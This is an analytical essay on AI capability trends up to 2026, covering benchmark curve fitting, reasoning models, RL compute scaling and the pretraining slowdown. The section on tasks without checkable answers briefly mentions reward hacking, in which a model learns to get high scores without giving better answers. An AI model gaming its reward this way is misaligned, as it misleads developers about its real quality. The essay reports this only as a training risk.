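The December analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2, on which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI built the last two from results on individual questions, using a version of the formula above.

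| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one bend if that lowers the BIC | Constant, or changing once |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Speeds up slightly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Slope rises steadily |
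| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Keeps speeding up |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Slope grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at date $t_0$ |

For METR's horizons, which were already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the series, a procedure called expanding-window validation. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after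 each window.

The choice of data points could have affected the result, so Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also removed individual models, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, to see whether a different curve would rank first. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

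Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have used this fit, because reasoning models did not yet exist. Its success is evidence that the split describes the period well, but not that anyone could have predicted the break.

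On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best, so the test found no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike in the settings that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. The series also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

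### The split between reasoning and other models

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, the rate was 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The first rate is based on 13 record-setting models and the second on 10. Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

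In September 2024, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. This jump may explain why the December analysis put the breakpoint so early. That analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not show a jump. If extended, the two lines in the later analysis would meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A jump in September followed by faster growth could therefore look like a bend several months earlier.

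There is also some evidence of a real speed-up before reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's scores, the best non-reasoning model went from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus, February 2024), and then to 137.6 (GPT-4.5) a year later. The average of 6 points a year combines almost no growth in the first year with 11 points in the second. GPT-4 may have been far ahead of the trend, or its score may be too high, since the 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. If neither is true, part of the 2024 acceleration happened in models without long reasoning, so reasoning models cannot have caused all of it.

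### A kink or a smooth curve

On each of the three accelerating measures, several other upward-curving fits predicted nearly as well as the separate lines. Epoch AI therefore could not determine a precise growth rate, or whether growth sped up at a particular moment or gradually.

A sudden change in slope is hard to distinguish from a gradual acceleration. If a line rises by 8 points a year for two years and by 15 points a year for the next two, a quadratic curve fitted to it stays within 1.3 points of it throughout, which is less than the typical scatter of individual models. Their forecasts differ by 2.8 points six months after the data end, and by almost 14 points after two years. A validation test that looks six months ahead therefore gives little information about which to use for a forecast several years ahead.

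Data from well after the supposed break are more informative, because a gradual acceleration should have continued. In Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This looks like a single change followed by steady growth, but it doesn't rule out a gradual acceleration. The quadratic in the example would have steepened by only about 3 points a year between those two periods, and the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone is large enough to hide that. Epoch AI's own simulations had one sharp breakpoint, and it noted that real accelerations might be more continuous and need different methods to detect.

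### Whether the ECI and time horizons corroborate each other

Epoch AI described its April 2024 breakpoint as consistent with one it estimated in METR's time horizons, which came in October 2024 and was followed by 40% faster growth. This agreement is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it would be if the two measures were independent. Both combine easier and harder tests on a single scale, so a flaw in how the tests fit together could create a false change in slope in both.

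*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the practice of plotting benchmark scores over time and looking for speed-ups and inflection points. A bend is evidence of faster progress only if equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal gains in ability. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, which may be shifted or stretched. Ho and colleagues found that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as S-curves did, but they did not compare how large the 2024 break would be under each.

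The benchmarks also changed at about the time of the break. Of those that Ho and colleagues list, 17 came out by November 2023 and 22 in April 2024 or later, with none in between. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding or tasks with many steps, which reasoning models do best. If such tests make up more of the index at its upper end, ECI points there reflect skill at long reasoning more than points lower down do. Fast progress in that skill would then look like faster progress in general ability.

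METR's task suite also joins two kinds of test, questions that take a few seconds and tasks with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its successor 98%. The difference is barely noticeable on a one-step question, but on a 20-step task the success rate rises from 36% to 67%. Longer tasks therefore separate models more sharply, and steady improvement could look like a speed-up once models moved on to them. In that case, both measures would bend because the tests had changed from single steps to long sequences.

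The timing does not fit this explanation well for METR's measure. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023, already well beyond the length of the short questions, and that was a year and a half before the breakpoint that Epoch AI found. METR fits one curve across both kinds of task, so some distortion could extend to longer horizons. But it could hardly explain the later growth from one hour to 12 hours, which is far above the lengths where the two kinds of task meet.

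The objection is harder to dismiss for the ECI. Its formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so adding tests with steeper slopes does not by itself change the index's trend. But the formula gives each model only one ability score, so it cannot correct for a change in the mix of skills the tests cover. WeirdML, a single benchmark, shows no speed-up, which is what we would expect if changing tests caused the speed-up in the ECI, although Epoch AI gives other possible explanations.

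This distortion could account for the whole break only if an ECI point gained since 2024 represented about half as much improvement as an earlier one. The changed mix of tests could plausibly have exaggerated the speed-up but is less likely to have created all of it. Researchers could check by refitting the index with only the benchmarks published before the break, but recent models score close to 100% on most of those, which leaves few tests that could still measure a change in pace.

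Even if the measures that sped up don't share a flaw, they overlap. MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock AIME contest make up much of the mathematics index and are also part of the ECI. The agreement between the measures is therefore weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

### Mathematics, programming and the rest

The three accelerating measures lean towards mathematics and programming, and laboratories could also have inflated scores by training for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for such inflation by comparing recent benchmarks on which a major laboratory had reported results with recent ones on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large. This is mildly reassuring about the benchmarks in the index, but it gives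 no information about kinds of work that the index hardly covers.

WeirdML is a programming test, so the speed-up may not even extend to all of programming. Repeating the analysis for work that people have to judge, such as giving advice or managing a project, would require a test that can measure models from both 2022 and 2026. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with that range, and it would like to add some from outside programming and mathematics.

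## How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could speed up progress

The usual explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is that AI companies began using reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. Mathematics and programming offer many such problems, and the evidence for a speed-up is also strongest in these fields. If the gains came mainly from a quick rise in spending on RL, they should shrink once RL takes up a large part of the training budget. If they came from better methods, the faster growth could last.

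### How checkable answers lead to longer reasoning

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described the method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It turned a pretrained model into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without using worked solutions written by people. In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program checked whether the final answer to a maths problem was right, or whether code passed a set of tests. The model earned one reward for a correct attempt and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

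The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of all 16 attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Leaving format aside, suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, its $A_i$ is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A company therefore needs problems that its model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

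The reward did not depend on length, but R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer during training. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach were presumably correct more often, so training made such behaviour more common. The model suddenly began to write "wait" much more often when it reviewed its reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 training steps, both accuracy and length jumped.

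Checking its own work helps a model most on long tasks. If the model in the earlier example, which got 95% of steps right, learned to notice and fix half of its mistakes, it would complete a 20-step task 60% of the time instead of 36%. A modest improvement in self-correction could therefore lengthen a model's time horizon considerably.

Longer reasoning also makes each answer more expensive, since a model that writes thirty times as many tokens uses at least thirty times as much inference compute. In 2024, there was plenty of room to spend more on each answer. Brown (2026) points out in *RL for LLMs* that training costs had already grown rapidly, but a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent.

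### What the first reasoning models achieved

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 in September 2024. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model. In programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors, up from the 11th for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 scored 77%, up from GPT-4o's 51%.

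OpenAI also published charts showing that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with both the compute used in RL and the compute used to answer. Extra inference compute helped even without further training. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with the usual 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

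R1 followed in January 2025, with benchmark scores close to o1's. In April, OpenAI released o3 and reported in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) that it had increased both RL compute and inference-time reasoning by about another factor of ten. The company also used RL to teach o3 when to search the web or run code. o3 performed better than o1 at the same cost and response time, so not all of its improvement came from spending more on each answer.

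### The catch-up argument

Companies could increase RL compute tenfold in a few months because they had started with so little of it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that this pace could not last. Once RL uses about as much compute as the largest training runs, it can grow only as fast as they do, about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, Epoch AI expected it to reach that point by about 2026.

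Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar point in a January 2025 essay that Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted faster progress in 2025 partly because RL budgets were small.

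How long the rapid growth could last depends on how little compute RL used at the start, and estimates for R1 differ. Epoch AI put its RL at about 20% of pretraining compute, at a cost of about $1 million. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, or 100,000 GPU-hours. The lower figure is more credible because Epoch AI assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, while the number of steps and maximum answer lengths DeepSeek published imply at most about 210 billion for R1-Zero. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 from its base model at $294,000, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, starting from 3.75% instead of 20% allows about three more months of rapid growth.

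Suppose pretraining compute stays at 100 units, while RL compute starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, the gap between the releases of o1 and o3.

| Month | RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold step is almost free, and the second nearly doubles the total. The third would multiply the total by 5.5 in four months, whereas growth of fourfold a year allows a factor of only 1.6. From month 8, RL can therefore grow no faster than the total, and the next tenfold step takes 20 months instead of four. (If pretraining compute also grows fourfold a year from the start, RL catches up after ten months instead of eight.)

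To turn this into a forecast, suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 3 points of capability on a scale like the ECI, and everything else adds 6 points a year. While RL compute grows tenfold every four months, capability rises at a rate of 15 points a year. After month 8, RL compute grows more slowly, and capability rises at 7.8 points a year. The table compares this forecast with one in which growth never speeds up and one in which it stays at the faster rate.

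| Months from start | Old slope | Catch-up, then slower growth | Lasting faster slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 6 | 12.6 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 20.4 | 30 |

The catch-up account and the lasting faster slope predict the same scores for the first eight months. Their predictions differ by 2.4 points after a year, little more than the scatter among individual models, and by almost 10 after two years. On the catch-up account, the main effect is a one-time gain of 6 points, equal to a year of progress at the old rate. In the long run this is closer to a level shift than a slope change, although growth stays slightly faster than before because RL compute still rises with total compute.

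The actual ECI rose by about 15 points a year for at least 21 months, from September 2024 to June 2026. If RL compute had grown tenfold every four months over that period, it would have increased more than 100,000-fold. To stay below pretraining compute, it would have had to start at less than 0.001% of it. It is hard to believe that the first reasoning models started that low, since R1-Zero's RL compute was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Either RL compute grew more slowly or something else kept progress fast.

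### When RL would catch up

In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, May 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that o3's RL had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. He thought AI companies had enough compute to scale RL up about 30 times further. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, they would reach that limit in about six months.

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that o3's reinforcement learning (RL) is widely believed to have used far less compute than its pretraining. By October 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but not quite there. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached that point.

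Besides compute, RL needs suitable problems and ways to score them, and in May 2025 Greenblatt believed that a shortage of these was limiting RL more than a shortage of chips. If people have to build most of them by hand, RL grows more slowly than in the worked example and the fast period lasts longer, but RL reaches the compute limit sooner if models can generate them. Companies may also need many trial runs to find out which problems and rewards work, and those runs would use up compute long before the main run did.

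Slower compute growth may slow capability growth less than in the example, which assumes that a tenfold increase in compute always adds 3 points. Epoch AI says most of the progress in reasoning models could have come from better data and algorithms, in which case progress might continue after compute growth slows. Redwood Research also expected much more algorithmic progress to remain possible once RL had caught up.

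### What more RL compute buys

Ord used OpenAI's o1 charts to compare the effects of increasing RL compute and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Since each line is roughly straight on a logarithmic axis, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. On this estimate, using ten times as much RL compute improves accuracy about as much as using three times as much inference compute.

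Ord then estimated how much more RL compute would match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier work suggests that 1,000 times as much inference compute would give a similar gain, so by Ord's exchange rate it would take a million times as much RL compute. Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown by about that much by October 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would take ten years at fourfold a year. Ord concluded that the cheap gains would end after RL compute grew about another tenfold.

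This claim is stronger than the catch-up argument because it concerns how much each tenfold increase in compute improves performance, as well as how fast the increases can come. It is also less well supported. Ord estimates the improvement mainly from AIME charts whose compute axes have no numbers, and compares it with pretraining using estimates from other settings. The calculation also assumes a fixed training method, although companies keep changing theirs.

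Khatri and colleagues measured how much the method matters, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They described the share of problems a model solves, $R$, as an S-curve in RL compute $C$:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. When $B$ is 1, a tenfold increase in compute from the midpoint takes the model from 50% of the possible gain to 91%, and another tenfold increase takes it only to 99%.

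On a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The performance ceiling depended on the method. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

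A single RL run therefore stops producing gains even with unlimited compute, but progress across releases need not slow, because each new model can start from a better base and train on harder problems with a better method. The catch-up argument omits the possibility that a series of S-curves with rising ceilings will look like a straight line, with a slope that depends on how fast companies raise the ceilings.

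It is hard to tell from a training run in progress whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two fits often looked almost identical. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's 2026 report on its model Muse Spark, whose training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps.

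If RL only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, without adding new ones, its gains would run out near the limits of the pretrained model. Cheng and colleagues let models try each problem up to 1,024 times. After RL, the models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. This suggests that training had concentrated on approaches the models already knew and made some rarer ones less likely.

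A planning task called BoxNet gave the opposite result. RL on maths problems raised the success rate of one of Alibaba's Qwen models from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show that RL can produce either result by changing how often a model picks each of its existing strategies, so solving more problems does not prove that a model has gained a new ability. The models in these studies had 12 to 14 billion parameters and a few hundred steps of training, so the results are weak evidence about the best models, whose training is much longer and more varied.

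### Whether the gains came from spending more on each answer

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at different lengths, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its base model. Ord drew a line through the newer model's scores at different output lengths and read off its score at the length the older model used. The gap between the two models' scores at that length is the direct benefit of reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

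| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer output (percentage points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the full gain required up to 30 times as many tokens. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its thinking mode was off. Ord points out that the newer model still wrote about twice as much as the older one in that mode, so they attributed some of the benefit of longer output to RL.

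Ord's figures are better at showing how the costs of the gain divide between training and inference than at showing what caused it. The gain from longer output also depends on RL, because without it the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. But a company pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model, so if progress depends on ever longer reasoning, it will eventually become too expensive.

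In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used METR's data to calculate an hourly rate for AI models, dividing the cost of reaching a given time horizon by its length. GPT-5's rate was about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on 2-hour tasks, and the higher rate matches METR's figure for a human software engineer. The rate for o3 was $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord called moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. The sample was small, and Ord warned that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from o1's, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

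Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a person also costs more for an eight-hour task than for a one-hour task, so a larger bill for a longer task does not show that a model has become less economical. The relevant measure is the model's cost as a fraction of the cost of a person doing the same work. If that fraction stays constant while horizons grow, the growth can continue without making AI more expensive than people. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

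The charts in Greenblatt's post use invented data, but METR's published results allow a test. When recent models succeed at tasks near their 50% horizon, they cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen as horizons have grown. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon has still doubled about every three months since 2024, almost the same rate as without a cap.

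These costs are much lower than Ord's because his figures depend on the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon, which has to cover expensive successes on tasks much longer than the horizon itself. GPT-5's median cost for a successful attempt at a one- to two-hour task was about $1.29. Successful attempts may be cheaper than typical ones, so 3% is probably too low for the full cost. But the dispute is mainly about the trend, and costs show no upward trend even when failures are included.

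The evidence therefore favours Greenblatt on the growth in time horizons since 2024. It does not refute Ord's October result, which concerns the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model on the same benchmark questions. Both can be right if longer answers produced much of the initial jump and other improvements produced most of the later growth. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are consistent with this, since they show a jump followed by a steeper slope.

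Even if costs start to grow faster than horizons, they may take years to become a constraint. Suppose a model costs 3% as much as a person, and its cost per task doubles every three months while its horizon doubles every four. Its cost relative to a person then doubles each year and reaches parity after about five years. Deliberately raising spending to the human level would give a one-time gain. Greenblatt suggests, as an illustration, that eight times as much inference compute might double the horizon on easily checked tasks. At that rate, going from 3% to 100% of the human cost would make the horizon about three times as long, which is roughly six months of growth at the recent pace.

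### A break that seems to come too early

The speed-up seems to have begun before reasoning models existed, which is evidence against their having caused it. A bent line fitted to METR's time horizons puts the breakpoint around February or March 2024, about six months before o1-preview. Several models without long reasoning also lie on the steeper part of the line.

The date of the breakpoint is uncertain. Refitting the line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, gives a median of late April 2024. The breakpoint falls before late February 2024 in a quarter of the refits and no later than the start of 2023 in about one in twenty. In nearly all of them, it still comes before o1-preview. However, every refit requires the lines before and after the breakpoint to meet, so a jump in September 2024 could appear as an earlier bend, as may have happened in the ECI.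 Epoch AI estimated that the breakpoint in METR's measure came in October 2024, a month after o1-preview.

The slow period before the break also affects the break's estimated date. On METR's original task suite, the time horizon rose only from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. A trend line fitted with a bend will tend to bend near the end of such a slow period, whatever caused the growth that followed. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of the earlier trend, some of the steep growth afterwards was a return to that trend.

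One possible explanation for the models without long reasoning is that companies were already using RL on checkable tasks without announcing it. Such training does not have to produce long reasoning. A model could learn to run its code, read the error and fix the problem while keeping its answers short. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, was so good at software tasks for its time that some observers suspected RL, and its October update roughly matched o1 on them. By then, DeepSeek had also published the RL algorithm it later used for R1, and OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. This explanation fits the dates and the models' strength in programming, but it is inferred from their performance, since the companies disclosed little about their training.

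An older kind of RL, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, doesn't match the timing of the break well. OpenAI used it in InstructGPT in 2022, well before all estimates of the break except the earliest refits.

Better training data could also explain faster progress. By 2023, researchers had reported good results from small sets of carefully chosen text, and companies later devoted a larger share of their data to software engineering. Redwood Research notes that a better mix of data can improve performance on practical tasks much more than it lowers pretraining loss. This could explain why models without long reasoning improved in 2024. But companies usually improve their data gradually, so progress would be more likely to accelerate gradually than suddenly.

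Stronger competition could also have made the frontier rise faster. For about a year after GPT-4 came out, no rival clearly beat it. When several companies are close to the front, the top score is the best of several attempts. If three equally good companies replace a single leader, and their models scatter by 2 ECI points around the same trend, the best of the three will be 1.7 points above the trend on average. This gain happens only once, so competition could keep progress faster only by making companies spend more or release models sooner. It also cannot explain why OpenAI's own rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024.

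Earlier RL on code should have helped mainly with programming, while better general data should have helped with a wider range of tasks, including those that depend on knowledge. If competition mattered most, the bend should be weaker in each company's own series than in the combined frontier. Only a few models set records between early 2024 and o1-preview, so the data cannot separate these explanations well. The bend's early date is a reason to doubt that long reasoning caused the whole speed-up, but only a weak reason to doubt that RL caused most of it.

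### Tasks without checkable answers

RL is harder to apply when a program can't check whether an answer is good. For general questions, DeepSeek trained a second model to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that an AI model had compared. DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of RL, because longer training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. Once that happens, more compute does not help and can make the answers worse.

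The first reasoning models improved unevenly. People comparing answers to open-ended prompts strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero was limited at writing and open-ended questions, and used other kinds of training to improve R1 on them. OpenAI's results for o3 were more encouraging. Outside experts found that it made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, and it did especially well in programming, business consulting and creative work. This gain was still much smaller than the improvement in competition maths from GPT-4o to o1.

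Experiments that train on one subject and test on others give mixed results. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made the Qwen model better at programming but did not improve its results on every task.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to how RL changes a model's choice of strategy. On 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. On their account, the model also improves in other subjects that call for the strategies rewarded in maths, but gets worse in those that call for strategies training has suppressed. A company could then spread the gains by training on a wider range of tasks, but it would need a reliable way to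 score each one. Where tasks can't be scored reliably, progress may have stayed close to its earlier rate even while scores in maths and programming rose much faster.

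## The reported slowdown in pretraining and its reversal in 2026

Reinforcement learning drew so much attention in 2024 and 2025 partly because pretraining seemed to have stopped producing worthwhile gains. Press reports in late 2024 described disappointing results from larger pretrained models. Figures OpenAI published two years later show that its pretraining loss barely fell between 2023 and the end of 2025, then fell about seven times as fast from February 2026. Whether the slowdown or the speedup was a trend break depends on how fast loss should have fallen if nothing had changed.

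### How loss falls as compute grows

Researchers describe the expected fall with a scaling law:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is pretraining loss and $C$ is pretraining compute, counted in arithmetic operations. $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no model can predict every next word. $A$ sets the size of the gap between the loss and the floor, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra compute shrinks it. A team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan made such laws well known in 2020. A power law appears as a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes (Weng 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). When the equation includes a floor, only the gap $L - E$ forms a straight line, and the loss itself gradually flattens.

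DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) trained more than 400 models for its 2022 version of the law and estimated the floor at 1.69. If a company splits its compute optimally between a larger model and more text, DeepMind's estimates imply that $A$ is about 1,070 and $\alpha$ is about 0.1535.

| Compute (operations) | Gap above the floor | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 0.449 | 2.139 | |
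| $10^{23}$ | 0.315 | 2.005 | 0.134 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.221 | 1.911 | 0.094 |
| $10^{25}$ | 0.156 | 1.846 | 0.065 |
| $10^{26}$ | 0.109 | 1.799 | 0.047 |

Each tenfold increase in compute closes about 30% of the remaining gap, so each step lowers the loss by less than the one before. The last step in the table uses a thousand times as much extra compute as the first and lowers the loss by about a third as much. A company could use ten times as much compute for each new model, see smaller improvements each time, and still be on the curve. A model with a loss above the curve would be evidence of a break, for example a loss of 1.83 instead of 1.80 at $10^{26}$ operations.

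This is hard to check because nobody knows the floor exactly. Epoch AI estimated it at 1.82 when it reanalysed DeepMind's data. If a company underestimates its floor, its largest models will have a higher loss than predicted, which looks much like a failure of the law. The constants also apply to only one recipe, meaning one kind of model, training method and collection of text, and a better recipe lowers the whole curve.

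### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on Orion, which OpenAI was preparing as its next major model after GPT-4. Employees who had tested it said it was better than earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers thought it was not reliably better at coding. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model and Anthropic's largest Claude model had also fallen short of the companies' hopes.

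Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much to persuade the field that larger models would be better, told Reuters that same month that results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At a conference in December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because compute was still growing but there was only one internet to train on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports by posting that there was no wall.

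OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It solved about 37% of the 2024 AIME problems, up from 9% for GPT-4o, but OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini solved 87%. GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025.

### What might have slowed down

People who said that pretraining had hit a wall could have meant that loss had stopped following the scaling law, that lower loss no longer made models much more useful, or that larger training runs had become impractical. The evidence for these claims differs considerably, and only a failure of the scaling law would surprise someone who believed in it.

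There is little sign that the law failed. According to the software company Weights & Biases, the GPT-4.5 team treated loss and perplexity as its core measures, ahead of benchmarks. GPT-4.5's loss was lower than that of any earlier model in OpenAI's record. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays several of OpenAI's loss values, along with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

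| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.5's loss was as low as the scaling law implied. They would need a chart of loss against training compute, which Raschka has asked for but OpenAI has not published. A modest shortfall is therefore still possible.

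The second claim, that lower loss had become less useful, is half right. GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, more than a year of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models, so lower loss still came with much greater ability. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, through a much cheaper method that made pretraining look weak by comparison.

That left OpenAI with little reason to keep paying for larger runs, and it seems to have stopped for a while. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. This means that for most of 2025, OpenAI's main models had weaker pretraining than GPT-4.5, which it had already built. gw attributes this to failure, calling it common knowledge that OpenAI had been unable to scale up pretraining for two years. The other obvious explanation is cost, since a company has to run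 a large model for every user. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Both explanations could be true, and both fit the claim that larger runs were impractical.

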